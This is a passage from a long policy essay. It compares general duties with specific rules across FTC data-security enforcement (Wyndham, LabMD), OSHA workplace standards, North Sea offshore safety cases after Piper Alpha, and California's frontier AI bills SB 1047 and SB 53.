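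Wyndham could easily have foreseen that. Companies could tell from the statutory test that costs and benefits would be weighed, much as in the Hand formula. The court admitted that some cases would be close, but the FTC accused Wyndham of having no firewalls at critical points, and the company had carried on much as before after two break-ins. When Wyndham objected that the FTC could then sue supermarkets over banana peels, the court answered that a supermarket where 619,000 customers slipped should hardly be immune.

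The court also considered what a careful company could have learned from the FTC's earlier work. A 2007 FTC guidebook had recommended firewalls, strong passwords and encryption, and in a 2006 complaint against another company, the FTC had made five allegations much like those against Wyndham. The court agreed that the settlement orders themselves were "of little use" as a guide to what the law required, which is a serious weakness in a system that consisted mostly of settlements. The ruling came before any trial, so the court took the FTC's allegations as true and left open whether Wyndham's security had in fact been unfair.

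### The LabMD file

The official who spoke of "reasonableness" was testifying in the case of LabMD, a laboratory that tested samples for cancer. According to the Eleventh Circuit's opinion in *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2018), someone installed LimeWire, a program for sharing music and videos, on the billing manager's computer in 2005, against company policy. The manager had marked her "My Documents" folder for sharing on the network, which two to five million people were using at any given time. From July 2007 to May 2008, the folder contained a 1,718-page file with the names, dates of birth, Social Security numbers and test codes of 9,300 people.

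Tiversa, a data security company, downloaded the file in February 2008 and offered to sell LabMD its help. It falsely claimed that other people were searching for the file and that copies were spreading. LabMD removed LimeWire but declined the offer, and in 2009 Tiversa arranged for the FTC to get the file.

The FTC's complaint of August 2013 went well beyond LimeWire, listing seven general failings, such as inadequate training and out-of-date operating systems, that "taken together" amounted to unreasonable security. An administrative judge dismissed the case because the FTC had not proved that anybody had suffered substantial injury or was likely to. In July 2016 the commissioners reversed that decision, holding that the disclosure itself harmed privacy. LabMD had by then stopped operating but still held its patients' data. The commissioners ordered it to maintain a comprehensive security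 programme "reasonably designed" to protect personal information, with safeguards appropriate to its size, its activities and the sensitivity of the data. The order would last at least twenty years.

LabMD asked the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia, to cancel the order. The court held that the order was too vague to enforce. This was one of several arguments LabMD had made, and it took up only six pages of the two sides' briefs, according to *The Devil Is in the Details* (2018), a commentary by the law firm Orrick.

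Judge Tjoflat reached that conclusion by imagining an attempt to enforce the order. In his example, the FTC complains that LabMD has not adopted some measure, "x", and asks a judge to hold the company in contempt.

1. LabMD calls an expert, who testifies that a reasonable programme does not need x. The FTC calls an equally qualified expert, who testifies that it does.
2. The order does not mention x, and nothing in it tells the judge which expert is right. The FTC must prove a violation by clear and convincing evidence, so it loses.
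3. If the judge sides with the FTC anyway and tells LabMD to adopt x, the judge has rewritten the order at a hearing that exists only to enforce it. The FTC may come back for "y", and then for "z".

By that stage, Tjoflat wrote, the FTC would in effect be LabMD's chief executive and the court its operating officer. The vagueness was more serious because of the penalties: breaking an FTC order could cost up to $41,484 for each violation, or for each day of a continuing one, which is about $15 million for a violation lasting a year. The court thought imposing such sums under an imprecise order might violate the constitutional right to due process.

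### What the ruling settled

The Eleventh Circuit decided that this order was unenforceable because an FTC order must tell a company specifically what to stop or do. The court assumed for the sake of argument that LabMD's poor security was an unfair practice, and it did not decide that the FTC lacks power over data security. It left open whether the exposure of the file had caused substantial injury and whether requiring "reasonable" security gave companies fair notice.

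The ruling is compatible with Wyndham. The Third Circuit considered whether a company could be liable for what it had already done, while the Eleventh considered whether a judge could punish a company for disobeying an order about its future conduct. A general standard can be clear enough to support liability but too vague to enforce as an order. A statutory duty of care for AI developers, such as one now before the US Senate, might therefore survive a challenge even if an order to guard a model's weights "reasonably" would not.

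Tjoflat's hypothetical somewhat favours the company because it assumes a measure on which good experts disagree. If LabMD had done nothing in response to the order, no competent expert would have called that reasonable. The court still struck down the whole order instead of leaving it in force for such clear cases.

The court also described an order it might have upheld, requiring LabMD to make it impossible for employees to install unauthorised programs. Anyone could have checked compliance, but the order would have addressed only the failure that had already come to light, not the old operating systems or the poor training. LabMD already had firewalls, antivirus software, password controls and a training programme, so the FTC had some reason to think the problem was how its data security worked as a whole.

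### More detailed orders

The FTC changed its orders the following year. Smith counts seven new ones in 2019, including one against the credit bureau Equifax, and says the agency had LabMD in mind. The orders still required a comprehensive programme, but added specific safeguards against the failings described in each complaint, such as encryption, yearly staff training or a system for installing software updates.

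The FTC also made the checks on compliance stricter. Outside assessors now had to identify the evidence for their conclusions, keep their documents and hand them over on request. The FTC could withhold approval from a poor assessor and make the company hire another. A senior officer of the company had to certify compliance every year.

### The Safeguards Rule

In finance, the FTC could write rules for a whole group of companies. A 1999 law required it to set security standards for financial companies that other regulators didn't cover, including mortgage brokers, payday lenders and tax preparers. Its Safeguards Rule of 2002 was almost as general as the LabMD order, which used much of the same wording. In October 2021 the commissioners voted 3–2 to make the rule more specific. They modeled the changes on New York's cybersecurity regulation for financial companies, according to JD Supra's *FTC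 Sharpens Its Cyber Enforcement Tool* (2021).

New York's financial regulator issued that regulation in 2017. It applies to anyone who operates, or is required to operate, under a licence from the regulator, as Krasnow (2022) explains in *The FTC Safeguards Rule Information Security Program Elements*. They must also certify their compliance to the regulator every year, a requirement the FTC did not copy.

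The old and new texts stand side by side in the FTC's *§ 314.4 Elements* (2022). The old rule told a company to design safeguards for the risks it had identified. The new one spells out several of them:

- The company must encrypt all customer information, both in storage and when sending it over outside networks.
- Anyone who uses its information systems must log in with multi-factor authentication, meaning at least two kinds of proof, such as a password and a fingerprint.
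- One named "Qualified Individual" must run the security programme and report to the board in writing at least once a year.

The testing clause shows the change most clearly. In 2002 the FTC told companies to "regularly test or otherwise monitor" their main safeguards. The 2021 text keeps that sentence and adds a schedule for any company without effective continuous monitoring. Here are both versions against the five parts of an enforceable limit:

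| Part | 2002 clause | 2021 addition |
|---|---|---|
| Thing measured | Effectiveness of the main safeguards | Whether the company has run two kinds of test |
| Threshold | "Regularly" | A penetration test every year; a check for known weaknesses every six months and after major changes |
| Method | Any test or monitoring | For penetration tests, assessors try to defeat the system's defences from outside or inside |
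| Who checks | The FTC, if it investigates | The FTC, if it investigates; the Qualified Individual reports results to the board |
| Consequence | FTC enforcement action | FTC enforcement action |

The 2021 addition supplies a threshold and a method. An investigator can ask for the date of the last penetration test, and the two experts in Tjoflat's example would have little to argue about. The last two rows have hardly changed. More importantly, the test has no pass mark. A company whose testers break in easily has still complied with the testing clause. It must then adjust its programme in light of the result, but how much adjustment is enough is again a matter of judgement.

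The FTC had to take the same care with definitions. It first proposed to define encryption as any transformation that left data hard to interpret without a key, but then realised that companies could claim to be encrypting data when they had merely scrambled it in a way that others could undo. The final definition, in the FTC's *Standards for Safeguarding Customer Information* (2021), requires consistency with "current cryptographic standards". This wording is a little less exact, but unlike EPA's list of air pollutants, it can keep up with the technology without a new rulemaking.

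The process was slow. The FTC opened its review in September 2016 and proposed the changes in 2019. In a later notice, also titled *Standards for Safeguarding Customer Information*, it postponed the start of the main new duties from December 2022 to June 2023.

### Evidence on breaches, and the case against checklists

There is little evidence on whether the specific rules reduced breaches. Phillips and Wilson (2019), two of the five commissioners, objected in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Noah Joshua Phillips and Commissioner Christine S. Wilson* that the FTC was copying New York's two-year-old regulation without any data on whether it worked. The closest quantitative evidence is a 2013 study, cited by Smith, which found that companies were about 35 percent less likely to report a breach if an IT executive was involved in top management. That supports putting someone senior in charge,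 but it isn't evidence for or against mandatory encryption or yearly tests. Companies that promote their IT executives may also be the ones that already take security seriously.

Counting breaches before and after a rule would not settle the question either, because the totals change so much that the effect of a single rule would be very hard to see. According to CDT, Californian businesses reported 131 breaches in 2012 and 178 in 2015, while the number of records affected rose from 2.6 million to 24 million.

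Phillips and Wilson complained more broadly that the FTC was giving up flexibility for a long list of requirements. They feared that companies would focus on procedures and paperwork and neglect the core of their security. Small firms would suffer most, since large ones can spread the cost of compliance over more customers. They also doubted that regulators knew better than a company's directors how much of the board's time security deserved. They thought the FTC could instead explain "reasonable" care through speeches and reports.

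That last suggestion is hard to reconcile with LabMD, because a speech cannot supply the missing "x" in an order. The rest of the complaint is stronger, and the FTC partly addressed it. Companies with information on fewer than 5,000 consumers do not need a written risk assessment, an incident response plan or an annual report to the board. A company that finds encryption infeasible may use another effective control if its Qualified Individual approves, and that person may also approve, in writing, an equivalent to multi-factor authentication. The last two exceptions again allow for judgement, but by someone the company chose. Industry groups still opposed most of the changes, while the security experts who commented generally supported them.

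The FTC kept the general duty alongside the list. The rule in force in August 2026, as published in the eCFR's *Standards for Safeguarding Customer Information*, still requires a programme that is "reasonably designed" and suited to the company's size and activities. LabMD's leak suggests why a regulator would want to keep that duty. The rule does not cover medical laboratories, but if it had, multi-factor authentication would not have helped, because the person sharing the folder was an authorised user. Disk encryption probably would not have helped either, since a computer decrypts files for the programs its user runs. Checks every six months might have caught LimeWire, which was on the computer for more than two years.

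## Workplace exposure limits and North Sea oil platforms: where fixed rules failed

American workplace safety law shows the danger of relying only on exact rules, although the FTC's trouble with LabMD might suggest that a regulator should always spell out what it wants. Around 1971 the US government adopted hundreds of exact limits on chemicals in workplace air, and it has hardly been able to change them since. The British government also relied on detailed rules for its offshore oil platforms until one platform burned in 1988, killing 167 people. It then moved back towards a general duty, but one far more demanding than reasonable care in negligence.

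### What an OSHA inspector must prove

The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 set up OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, which can issue specific rules called standards. Where no standard covers a danger, OSHA can use the Act's "general duty clause", which requires employers to keep workplaces "free from recognized hazards" that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. A House committee explained at the time that the clause was for workers in circumstances so unusual that nobody had written a standard for them.

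Read literally, "free from" would make an employer answer for every accident. The federal appeals court in Washington ruled in 1973 that Congress meant only hazards an employer can prevent. For a citation to stand, OSHA has to prove four things:

1. An activity or condition in the workplace presented a hazard to an employee.
2. The employer or its industry recognised the hazard.
3. The hazard was likely to cause death or serious physical harm, or did cause it.
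4. There was a feasible way to eliminate the hazard or materially reduce it.

OSHA can cite an employer before anyone is hurt. But it must prove all four points, and if the employer already has a safety programme, OSHA must also show that the programme is inadequate.

### The killer whale case

The general duty clause covers dangers that no one drafting rules would have listed. GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) recounts that OSHA used the clause against Walmart after about 2,000 shoppers surged into a store for a holiday sale in 2008 and trampled a worker to death. The best-known example is the D.C. Circuit's decision in *SeaWorld of Florida, LLC v. Thomas E. Perez* (2014).

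In February 2010 Dawn Brancheau, a trainer at SeaWorld's park in Orlando, was lying on a platform a few inches under water during a show when a killer whale called Tilikum pulled her into the pool, and she drowned. OSHA had no standard on killer whales, so it cited SeaWorld under the general duty clause and said that trainers should work behind barriers or at a distance.

SeaWorld contested only whether it had recognised the hazard and whether the remedy was feasible. Its own records undermined its first argument. Tilikum had killed a trainer at another park in 1991, and SeaWorld had special rules for him that kept visitors several feet away. Its incident reports described whales turning aggressive without the warning signs trainers had learned to watch for. On feasibility, SeaWorld had already stopped deep-water performances and moved trainers away from Tilikum after the death, and it never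 argued that this had hurt its profits. The company also complained that it had no fair notice of what the law required. The court replied that SeaWorld could have expected the law to require precautions it had itself taken after earlier incidents.

A general duty can lead to a precise order, such as one on the distance between a trainer and a whale. The order came only after a death, however, and the penalty was small. OSHA had proposed $70,000 for a wilful violation, but an administrative judge reduced it to $7,000, partly because no specific standard had made it clear to SeaWorld that its conduct was illegal. The case was also unusually easy to prove because SeaWorld kept careful records. A company that wrote nothing down would have been harder to cite, so the duty gives companies a reason not to keep records, as liability does for AI developers.

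Other citations fail for the reason the LabMD order did. In OSHRC's *Americold Logistics*, a judge at the commission that hears employers' challenges rejected a general duty citation partly because some of OSHA's proposed fixes only described a desired result or were too vague to assess. According to Safety+Health's *OSHA's General Duty Clause*, the four-part test is one reason such citations are a small share of the total. OSHA officials told GAO that using the clause takes a lot of staff time. They also said it may not work at all when a hazard is just emerging, because they cannot show that anyone recognises it, which is a serious weakness in a law meant to deal with new dangers.

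### Limits from 1968

On paper, OSHA's chemical limits are much easier to enforce. A permissible exposure limit is usually the highest average concentration of a substance that workers may breathe over an eight-hour shift. An inspector can sample the air, compare the result with the limit and propose a fine if it is higher.

Congress gave OSHA two years to adopt existing federal standards and industry consensus standards without the usual hearings. Most of the exposure limits it adopted came, through an older law on government contractors, from a list that a private association of industrial hygienists had published in 1968. The old limits are still the law, although OSHA now describes many of them on its website as outdated and inadequate, and recommends that employers consider using stricter ones. Since 1970, it has set new limits for only 16 substances under its normal procedure.

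An outdated limit can be worse than no limit. J. J. Keller, a compliance advisory firm, notes that OSHA must not use the general duty clause where a standard already covers the hazard, and normally must not use it to require more than the standard does. An employer that stays within a 1968 limit therefore has a good defense if an inspector objects, even if the whole industry knows the limit is too high. Negligence law usually treats compliance as a minimum, but American workers generally cannot sue their employers for negligence, because a no-fault compensation system has replaced those lawsuits.

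### The cost of changing a number

OSHA did try to update its limits. In 1978 it cut the limit for benzene, which causes leukaemia, from 10 parts per million (ppm) to 1. Like EPA, it assumed that carcinogens have no safe dose, so it set the limit as low as it thought industry could manage. The Supreme Court struck down the new limit in 1980 because OSHA had not first found that workers faced a "significant risk" under the existing one.

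The main opinion gave a rough idea of what counted as a significant risk. A one in a billion chance of dying of cancer from drinking chlorinated water clearly would not, but a one in a thousand chance of dying from regularly breathing petrol vapour might well. OSHA has since used one in a thousand over a working life as its benchmark. In 1987 it issued a benzene standard that met the test and again set the limit at 1 ppm.

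The Court's requirement is reasonable for a single substance, since an agency that never had to show a risk could impose large costs for almost no benefit. It becomes a serious obstacle when there are hundreds of old limits to correct. In 1989 OSHA tried to do this with one rule that set or updated limits for more than 400 substances and lowered 212 existing ones. The rule took 15 months, the shortest time of the 58 significant standards that GAO studied. In 1992 the Eleventh Circuit, the court that later rejected the LabMD order, threw out the whole rule. Although OSHA had been able to adopt the original limits in bulk, it had to show for each substance that current exposure posed a significant risk and that the new limit reduced that risk as far as feasible, and it had not done so.

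The 58 standards, issued between 1981 and 2010, took an average of seven years and nine months, and one for scaffolds took 19 years. OSHA has to show that each standard is technically and economically feasible in every industry it affects, but its staff can usually visit workplaces to collect the evidence only if the employer agrees. Courts require "substantial evidence", the same demanding test that EPA faced over asbestos. Priorities also change with each new political appointee. In the late 1990s OSHA put nearly 50 full-time standards staff on a rule about strain injuries, neglecting other work, and Congress then cancelled the rule.

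Deadlines seem to have sped up rulemaking, as they did for EPA's rules on hazardous air pollutants after 1990. Congress or the courts set time frames for nine of the 58 standards, and those nine took an average of 55 months. GAO's figures imply that the other 49 averaged about 100 months. Part of the gap arose because Congress also excused at least three of the nine from parts of the usual procedure.

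OSHA can issue an emergency standard that takes effect at once but must replace it within six months. The agency issued nine between 1971 and 1983, and courts blocked or struck down all or part of five. One of the five lowered the limit for asbestos in 1983. OSHA estimated that six months of the lower limit would prevent at least 80 deaths, but the court found the estimate too uncertain.

Delays in rulemaking also cause harm. According to testimony to the Senate HELP Committee, federal accident investigators urged OSHA to write a rule on explosive dust. Two years later, OSHA was still struggling to produce one when sugar dust exploded at a refinery near Savannah, Georgia, and killed 14 workers.

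### American workplace limits in 2026

OSHA has issued some of the delayed standards. It started work on a new silica limit in 1997 and issued it in 2016, and started on a new beryllium limit in 2000 and issued it in 2017. Most of the old limits have not changed.

Trichloroethylene (TCE), a degreasing solvent that causes cancer, shows how far out of date a limit can be. California enforces its own workplace limits, and Occupational Health & Safety's *California Proposes Much Lower Worker Exposure Limit for Cancer-Causing TCE* (2026) reports that the state wants to lower its limit from 25 ppm to 0.24 ppm. A state board calculated that a full career at 25 ppm, the limit since 1988, would cause 106 cancers among every 1,000 workers, compared with one at 0.24 ppm. The board's estimate that the change could prevent 376 cancers is an upper bound, because it assumes that all 3,582 workers at businesses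 using TCE breathe at least 25 ppm. OSHA's federal limit is 100 ppm, though EPA acted separately against the solvent in 2024 under the reformed chemicals Act.

OSHA's current plans do little about workplace exposure limits. AIHA's *Regulatory Agenda Previews OSHA Actions on Emergency Response, Substance-Specific Standards* (2026) lists proposals to allow different types of respirators under 13 existing standards, and schedules final action on a heat rule for October 2027. ISHN's *New Regulatory Agenda Updates OSHA Standards Action* reports that until then OSHA relies on the general duty clause to protect workers from heat, and that seven states have written their own heat rules.

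The clause may also become narrower. In July 2025 OSHA proposed in the Federal Register (2025), the government's official journal, to exclude some inherently risky work. As Jenner & Block's *OSHA’s Deregulatory Agenda Takes Shape* explains, OSHA could no longer use the clause against risks intrinsic to professional, athletic or entertainment occupations. The proposal draws on the dissent in the SeaWorld case by Judge Brett Kavanaugh, now a Supreme Court justice, who questioned whether officials should protect willing performers from themselves. Sidley's *OSHA Schedules Public Hearings on Deregulatory Proposals* (2026) reported that OSHA would take testimony on the change, and NASP's *Nothing Is Final Yet* noted that it had not been adopted when the summer's hearings began. An agency can evidently narrow a general duty by reinterpreting it, just as a court can expand one.

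### Piper Alpha

Piper Alpha was an oil and gas platform in the British part of the North Sea, run by the American company Occidental. On 6 July 1988 there were 226 people aboard. The public inquiry, led by the Scottish judge Lord Cullen, could only reconstruct what happened, because most of the platform had sunk. In its most likely explanation, workers doing routine maintenance that day removed a safety valve from one of two pumps and covered the opening with a metal plate. That evening the other pump stopped. The night crew started the first pump, not knowing that its valve was missing. Flammable liquid escaped around the plate, and at about ten o'clock it exploded.

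The platform's firewalls could resist a fire but not a blast. The fire pumps did not start automatically because the crew had switched them to manual to protect divers in the water. Nobody could reach the pumps to start them by hand. Neighbouring platforms went on pumping oil into a shared pipeline. About twenty minutes after the explosion, a gas pipeline burst and the fire became uncontrollable. Many of the dead were in the accommodation block, where they had gone to wait for helicopters that could not land in the smoke.

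North Sea oil platforms were subject to both specific rules and a general duty. After a drilling rig, the *Sea Gem*, collapsed in 1965 and killed 13 men, Parliament responded in 1971 with an Act under which officials wrote detailed regulations on matters such as construction and fire-fighting equipment. In 1977 the government extended the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 offshore. That Act requires employers to protect their workers "so far as is reasonably practicable".

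In *The Public Inquiry into the Piper Alpha Disaster* (1990), Cullen criticised the detailed regulations for prescribing solutions instead of setting objectives. They had fallen behind the technology, and he saw a danger that companies would put compliance ahead of safety and avoid better ideas that the rules did not mention. A company could satisfy separate requirements for pumps, walls and lifeboats without analysing what would happen to the people in the accommodation block if a gas pipeline burst below them. Regulations from 1984 already required operators of onshore chemical plants to submit that kind of analysis.

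Piper Alpha is weaker evidence against fixed rules than it may seem, because the general duty had failed too. The Department of Energy, which also promoted oil production, enforced both the fixed rules and the general duty. One of its inspectors had visited the platform in June 1988, but Cullen thought the department's inspections were too superficial to be much use as a test of safety. Occidental had a written permit system meant to stop anyone from starting a pump under repair, but its staff often did not follow it. Making the rules more detailed or more general would not have solved that problem.

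### A safety case before operation

The government accepted all 106 of Cullen's recommendations. It transferred offshore safety to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, which had no role in promoting oil. It also required a "safety case" for every installation, meaning a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the installation is safe enough for its stated use. Under regulations made in 1992, the process works like this:

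1. The operator identifies every hazard that could cause a major accident.
2. It evaluates the risks and shows that its precautions reduce them as low as is reasonably practicable.
3. It shows that its management system can keep those precautions working, and that it has arrangements for auditing them.
4. It submits the case to HSE, whose specialists question it and decide whether to accept it.
5. It runs the installation as the case describes, and revises the case before making major changes.

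Operators of existing platforms had until November 1993 to submit a safety case and until November 1995 to have it accepted. After that, operating without an accepted case was a criminal offence. The operator remains responsible for safety after the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) accepts its case, and cannot use that acceptance as a defence if the platform explodes.

The fifth step turns the general duty into specific limits. Suppose an operator's safety case relies on a valve that closes within 30 seconds and is tested every six months. An inspector can time the valve and ask for the test records. The safety case names these measures because the company put them there, whereas the LabMD order never named the disputed measure "x".

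Cullen wanted to keep some fixed requirements. Each platform must have a temporary refuge where the crew can survive while they wait to escape, and HSE has expected the chance of an accident overwhelming this refuge to be no more than about 1 in 1,000 a year. In 1989, before Cullen reported, the government ordered operators to fit emergency shutdown valves to the pipelines connected to their platforms, a simple technical rule that directly addressed what had made the Piper Alpha fire so deadly.

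### "As low as reasonably practicable"

The test in the second step comes from a coal mining case, *Edwards v. National Coal Board* (1949). The unsupported side of an underground road had collapsed and killed a miner. The law required mine owners to make such roads secure unless this was not reasonably practicable. Lord Justice Asquith held that the owner must weigh the risk, before any accident, against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble". The owner may leave out a precaution only if there is a "gross disproportion" between the two and the risk is insignificant compared with the sacrifice.

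The Hand formula, from two years earlier, weighs the same things but excuses a company as soon as the burden B exceeds the expected loss, P × L. Under the British test, a company has an excuse only if

B > k × P × L,

where *k* is a number greater than one. The law doesn't fix *k*. For the inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station in the 1980s, HSE suggested up to 3 for risks to workers and about 10 for high risks to the public.

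Imagine a gas detection system that would halve the chance of an explosion on a platform with 20 years left to run. The explosion would kill 50 people and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year. The system would prevent an expected

50 × 1/1,000 × 1/2 × 20 = 0.5 deaths.

If the operator values each death prevented at £2 million, the benefit is £1 million. Under the Hand formula, the operator could do without the system if it cost £2 million. With *k* at 3, the operator would have to install it at that price, and even at £2.9 million.

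Some risks are too high whatever it would cost to reduce them. HSE generally treats a 1 in 1,000 chance of death per year as the most that any worker should face. An operator below that ceiling must still keep reducing the risk until the next precaution would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. OSHA's benchmark is a similar figure, but it covers a whole career, and the agency may struggle to justify any limit on risks below it.

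The calculation still depends on P, and a company that wants to avoid spending money can choose optimistic estimates. The procedure around the test helps more with this than the test itself, because HSE's engineers can challenge the estimates before the platform has permission to operate.

### The accident record

No fire or explosion on a British platform since 1988 has killed nearly as many people as Piper Alpha did. This is encouraging, but disasters of that size were rare before the reform too. Piper Alpha was the only one in the 24 years after drilling began in the British North Sea in 1964. If the old system had continued and averaged one every 24 years, the chance of none in the 33 years after 1993 would be e^(−33/24), or about one in four.

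Leaks of oil and gas are more informative because there are many more of them, and each could have started a fire. HSE began keeping a dedicated record of leaks only in 1992, so there is no good count from before Piper Alpha. The number it classed as major or significant fell from more than 100 a year in the late 1990s to 61 in 2008/09, then rose to 85 the following year. In 2007, a three-year inspection programme found that some companies were maintaining safety-critical equipment badly, although every platform had an accepted safety case.

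A comparison with the United States, which then relied mainly on prescriptive offshore rules, also favours the European approach. *Deep Water* (2011), the report of the presidential commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon blowout, found that offshore workers in American waters died at more than four times the European rate per hour worked between 2004 and 2009, though many of the same companies operated in both. But the European figures include Norway, which sets goals for operators without using British-style safety cases. The shutdown valves of 1989 probably also contributed to Britain's record. The evidence is consistent with the new system having made platforms safer, but it cannot separate the effect of the safety case from the effects of better equipment, a new regulator and the industry's memory of 167 deaths.

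### The Nimrod safety case

A safety case can also be worthless. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a type of patrol aircraft in service since 1969, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after mid-air refuelling, and all 14 people aboard died. Fuel had probably leaked onto a very hot pipe, a danger that had been part of the design for decades.

The Ministry of Defence had a safety case for the Nimrod, which the aircraft's manufacturer, BAE Systems, had finished less than two years earlier. Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior lawyer, examined it in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) and called it "a lamentable job from start to finish". He considered it the best chance to find the fault. But the people involved assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for thirty years, so they treated the work as documenting what they already believed. BAE left about 40 percent of the hazards "open"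 and another 30 percent "unclassified", and the ministry agreed that the job was complete without realising this. The independent adviser, the defence technology company QinetiQ, approved the work without properly reading the reports.

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter, have people who knew the aircraft write them, and rename them "risk cases" so that the writers would start by looking for danger. His point applies to any industry in which the people writing a safety case want a particular answer. It also suggests why the offshore system held up better. The Ministry was buying the safety case, operating the aircraft and supervising its own safety, and no outside body had the power to keep the fleet on the ground until someone had read the safety case critically.

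### Who has to persuade whom

The general duty in Britain's 1974 Act is about as vague as the American clause. The two systems differ much more in procedure:

| | US general duty clause | US exposure limit | North Sea safety case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the detail | OSHA, in each citation | OSHA, in a national rule | The operator, for its own platform |
| When | Usually after an accident or inspection | Years in advance, with no duty to update | Before operation, and again before major changes |
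| Who must prove what | OSHA proves all four elements | OSHA proves a significant risk before setting the limit | The operator shows that it has reduced the risk far enough |
| If the proof is inadequate | The citation fails | The old limit stays | The platform may not operate |

The last row explains much of the difference. When evidence is missing or experts disagree, an American employer can usually carry on as before. A North Sea operator loses production every day until it has satisfied HSE, so it has a reason to provide the evidence, which it is also better placed to collect. The burden stays with the operator afterwards, because in a prosecution under the 1974 Act it has to prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more.

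Requiring a company to show that its operations are safe achieves little if the regulator can't judge its argument. HSE had to recruit specialists in fires, explosions and offshore structures, and it later began charging operators for the specialists' time. It also had only a few hundred installations to supervise, while OSHA covers more than eight million workplaces. Frontier AI is closer to the North Sea in this respect because it has few developers.

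A regulator checking a safety case for a highly capable AI model would have much less evidence to go on than an offshore inspector had. Offshore engineers had long records of how often valves stick and pipes leak, so an operator and an inspector could argue about numbers that both had reason to trust.

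## California: from reasonable care to published safety plans

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest AI models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, but the governor vetoed it. A year later he signed SB 53, which instead requires large developers to publish a safety plan and follow it. North Sea operators must follow their safety cases in much the same way, but California does not require a regulator to accept the plan before the company goes ahead.

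### How SB 1047 changed

Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. An early version let a developer claim a "limited duty exemption" before training a model if the developer could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model would have a hazardous capability. Legislators later replaced those words with "provide reasonable assurance", according to a marked-up text on LegiPlex.

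By June the exemption was being removed, but the phrase had spread to the rest of the bill. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) describes a requirement that each developer have a written safety protocol giving "reasonable assurance" that it would not produce a model with an unreasonable risk of causing critical harm. A new state body, the Frontier Model Division, would accredit auditors. From 2028 a developer would need an auditor's certificate before releasing a model, which is the closest California came to the North Sea system.

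Wiener softened the bill in August. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written by Calvin on behalf of one of the bill's sponsors, lists the changes. "Reasonable assurance" became "reasonable care" throughout, because models can behave unexpectedly and nobody can foresee every harm. Under the new standard, a developer would answer only for its own conduct and would not have to vouch for the model itself. The amendments also abolished the Frontier Model Division and moved its main tasks to an existing agency. Many of the changes followed suggestions from the AI company Anthropic, according to press reports cited in IAPP's *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill*.

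### What the final bill required

The final text, available in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a cost of more than $100 million. It also covered versions of those models that were fine-tuned, or trained further, with at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP at a cost of more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency would have reset the compute thresholds every year but could not have changed the dollar amounts.

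"Critical harm" meant any of the following, if the model caused it or materially enabled it:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- the same amount of harm from a model that acted with limited human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it;
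- other grave harms of comparable severity.

Before training, a developer had to secure the model against theft, make sure it could shut the model down, and write its safety protocol. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm, and keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. If there was an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, it could not release the model or use it internally for anything except training and evaluation. An independent auditor would check compliance every year.

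Reasonable care and unreasonable risk are general standards and, like the Hand formula, leave it uncertain how much care is enough. But the bill had three provisions for making them more specific. The protocol had to state its requirements objectively, so that a third party could "readily ascertain" whether the developer had followed them. A court judging reasonable care would consider, among other things, whether the protocol was worse than those of developers with comparably powerful models, which is close to the rule in the case of the tugs without radios. From 2027, the state agency would issue yearly guidance, including more specific requirements under the general duties. Developers had to consider this guidance but did not have to follow it.

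### Liability before a catastrophe

The common description of SB 1047 as a bill that let the state sue only after a catastrophe is wrong in two ways. IAPP's article, for example, refers to the attorney general suing "in the event a company's AI causes a catastrophic event".

The attorney general could seek a penalty for any violation that caused death, bodily harm, theft or damage to property, even if the harm was not catastrophic. The same clause covered violations that had caused no harm but posed "an imminent risk or threat to public safety". The penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30 percent for later violations. If that computing power cost $100 million, the maximum would be $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one.

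The bill also let the attorney general ask a court for an injunction, an order to do something or stop doing it, even if no harm had occurred. Calvin notes that California courts grant injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury, so an injunction would have been hard to get.

The mistake has some basis in the August amendments, which removed civil penalties for violations that neither harmed nor threatened anyone. A company that skipped its safety protocol could then be fined only if harm or imminent danger followed. The final bill was therefore stronger than negligence law but weaker than a rule that an inspector can enforce on the breach alone.

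### The veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to the bill's coverage and did not complain that "reasonable care" was vague. He wrote that a law aimed at the most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to large models even for basic uses, regardless of whether the setting was high-risk. He wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems can do, but agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

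Newsom did not explain how to widen the law to cover small models while also narrowing it to exempt large models with harmless uses. The law he signed a year later also starts at 10^26 FLOP, so the threshold alone is unlikely to have decided his veto.

### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) criticize the threshold in more detail in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. They argue that a frontier AI law should set its threshold by the size of the company, measured for example by yearly spending on AI research or computing power, rather than the size of the model.

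They argue in part that training compute is becoming a worse guide to what a model can do. In September 2024, the month of the veto, OpenAI released o1 and o1-mini, models that work through a question at length before answering. They perform better with more computing power at the time of use, which a threshold based on training compute does not count. The small o1-mini outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered it.

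Compute is also hard to count. Legislators would have to decide whether a developer should include the computation it used to generate training data, or a training run that failed and had to restart. They would also have to decide whether a successor counts if a covered model designed a way to train it with less compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that legislators could answer such questions, but different states might answer them differently, and a company could arrange its training to stay just below the threshold.

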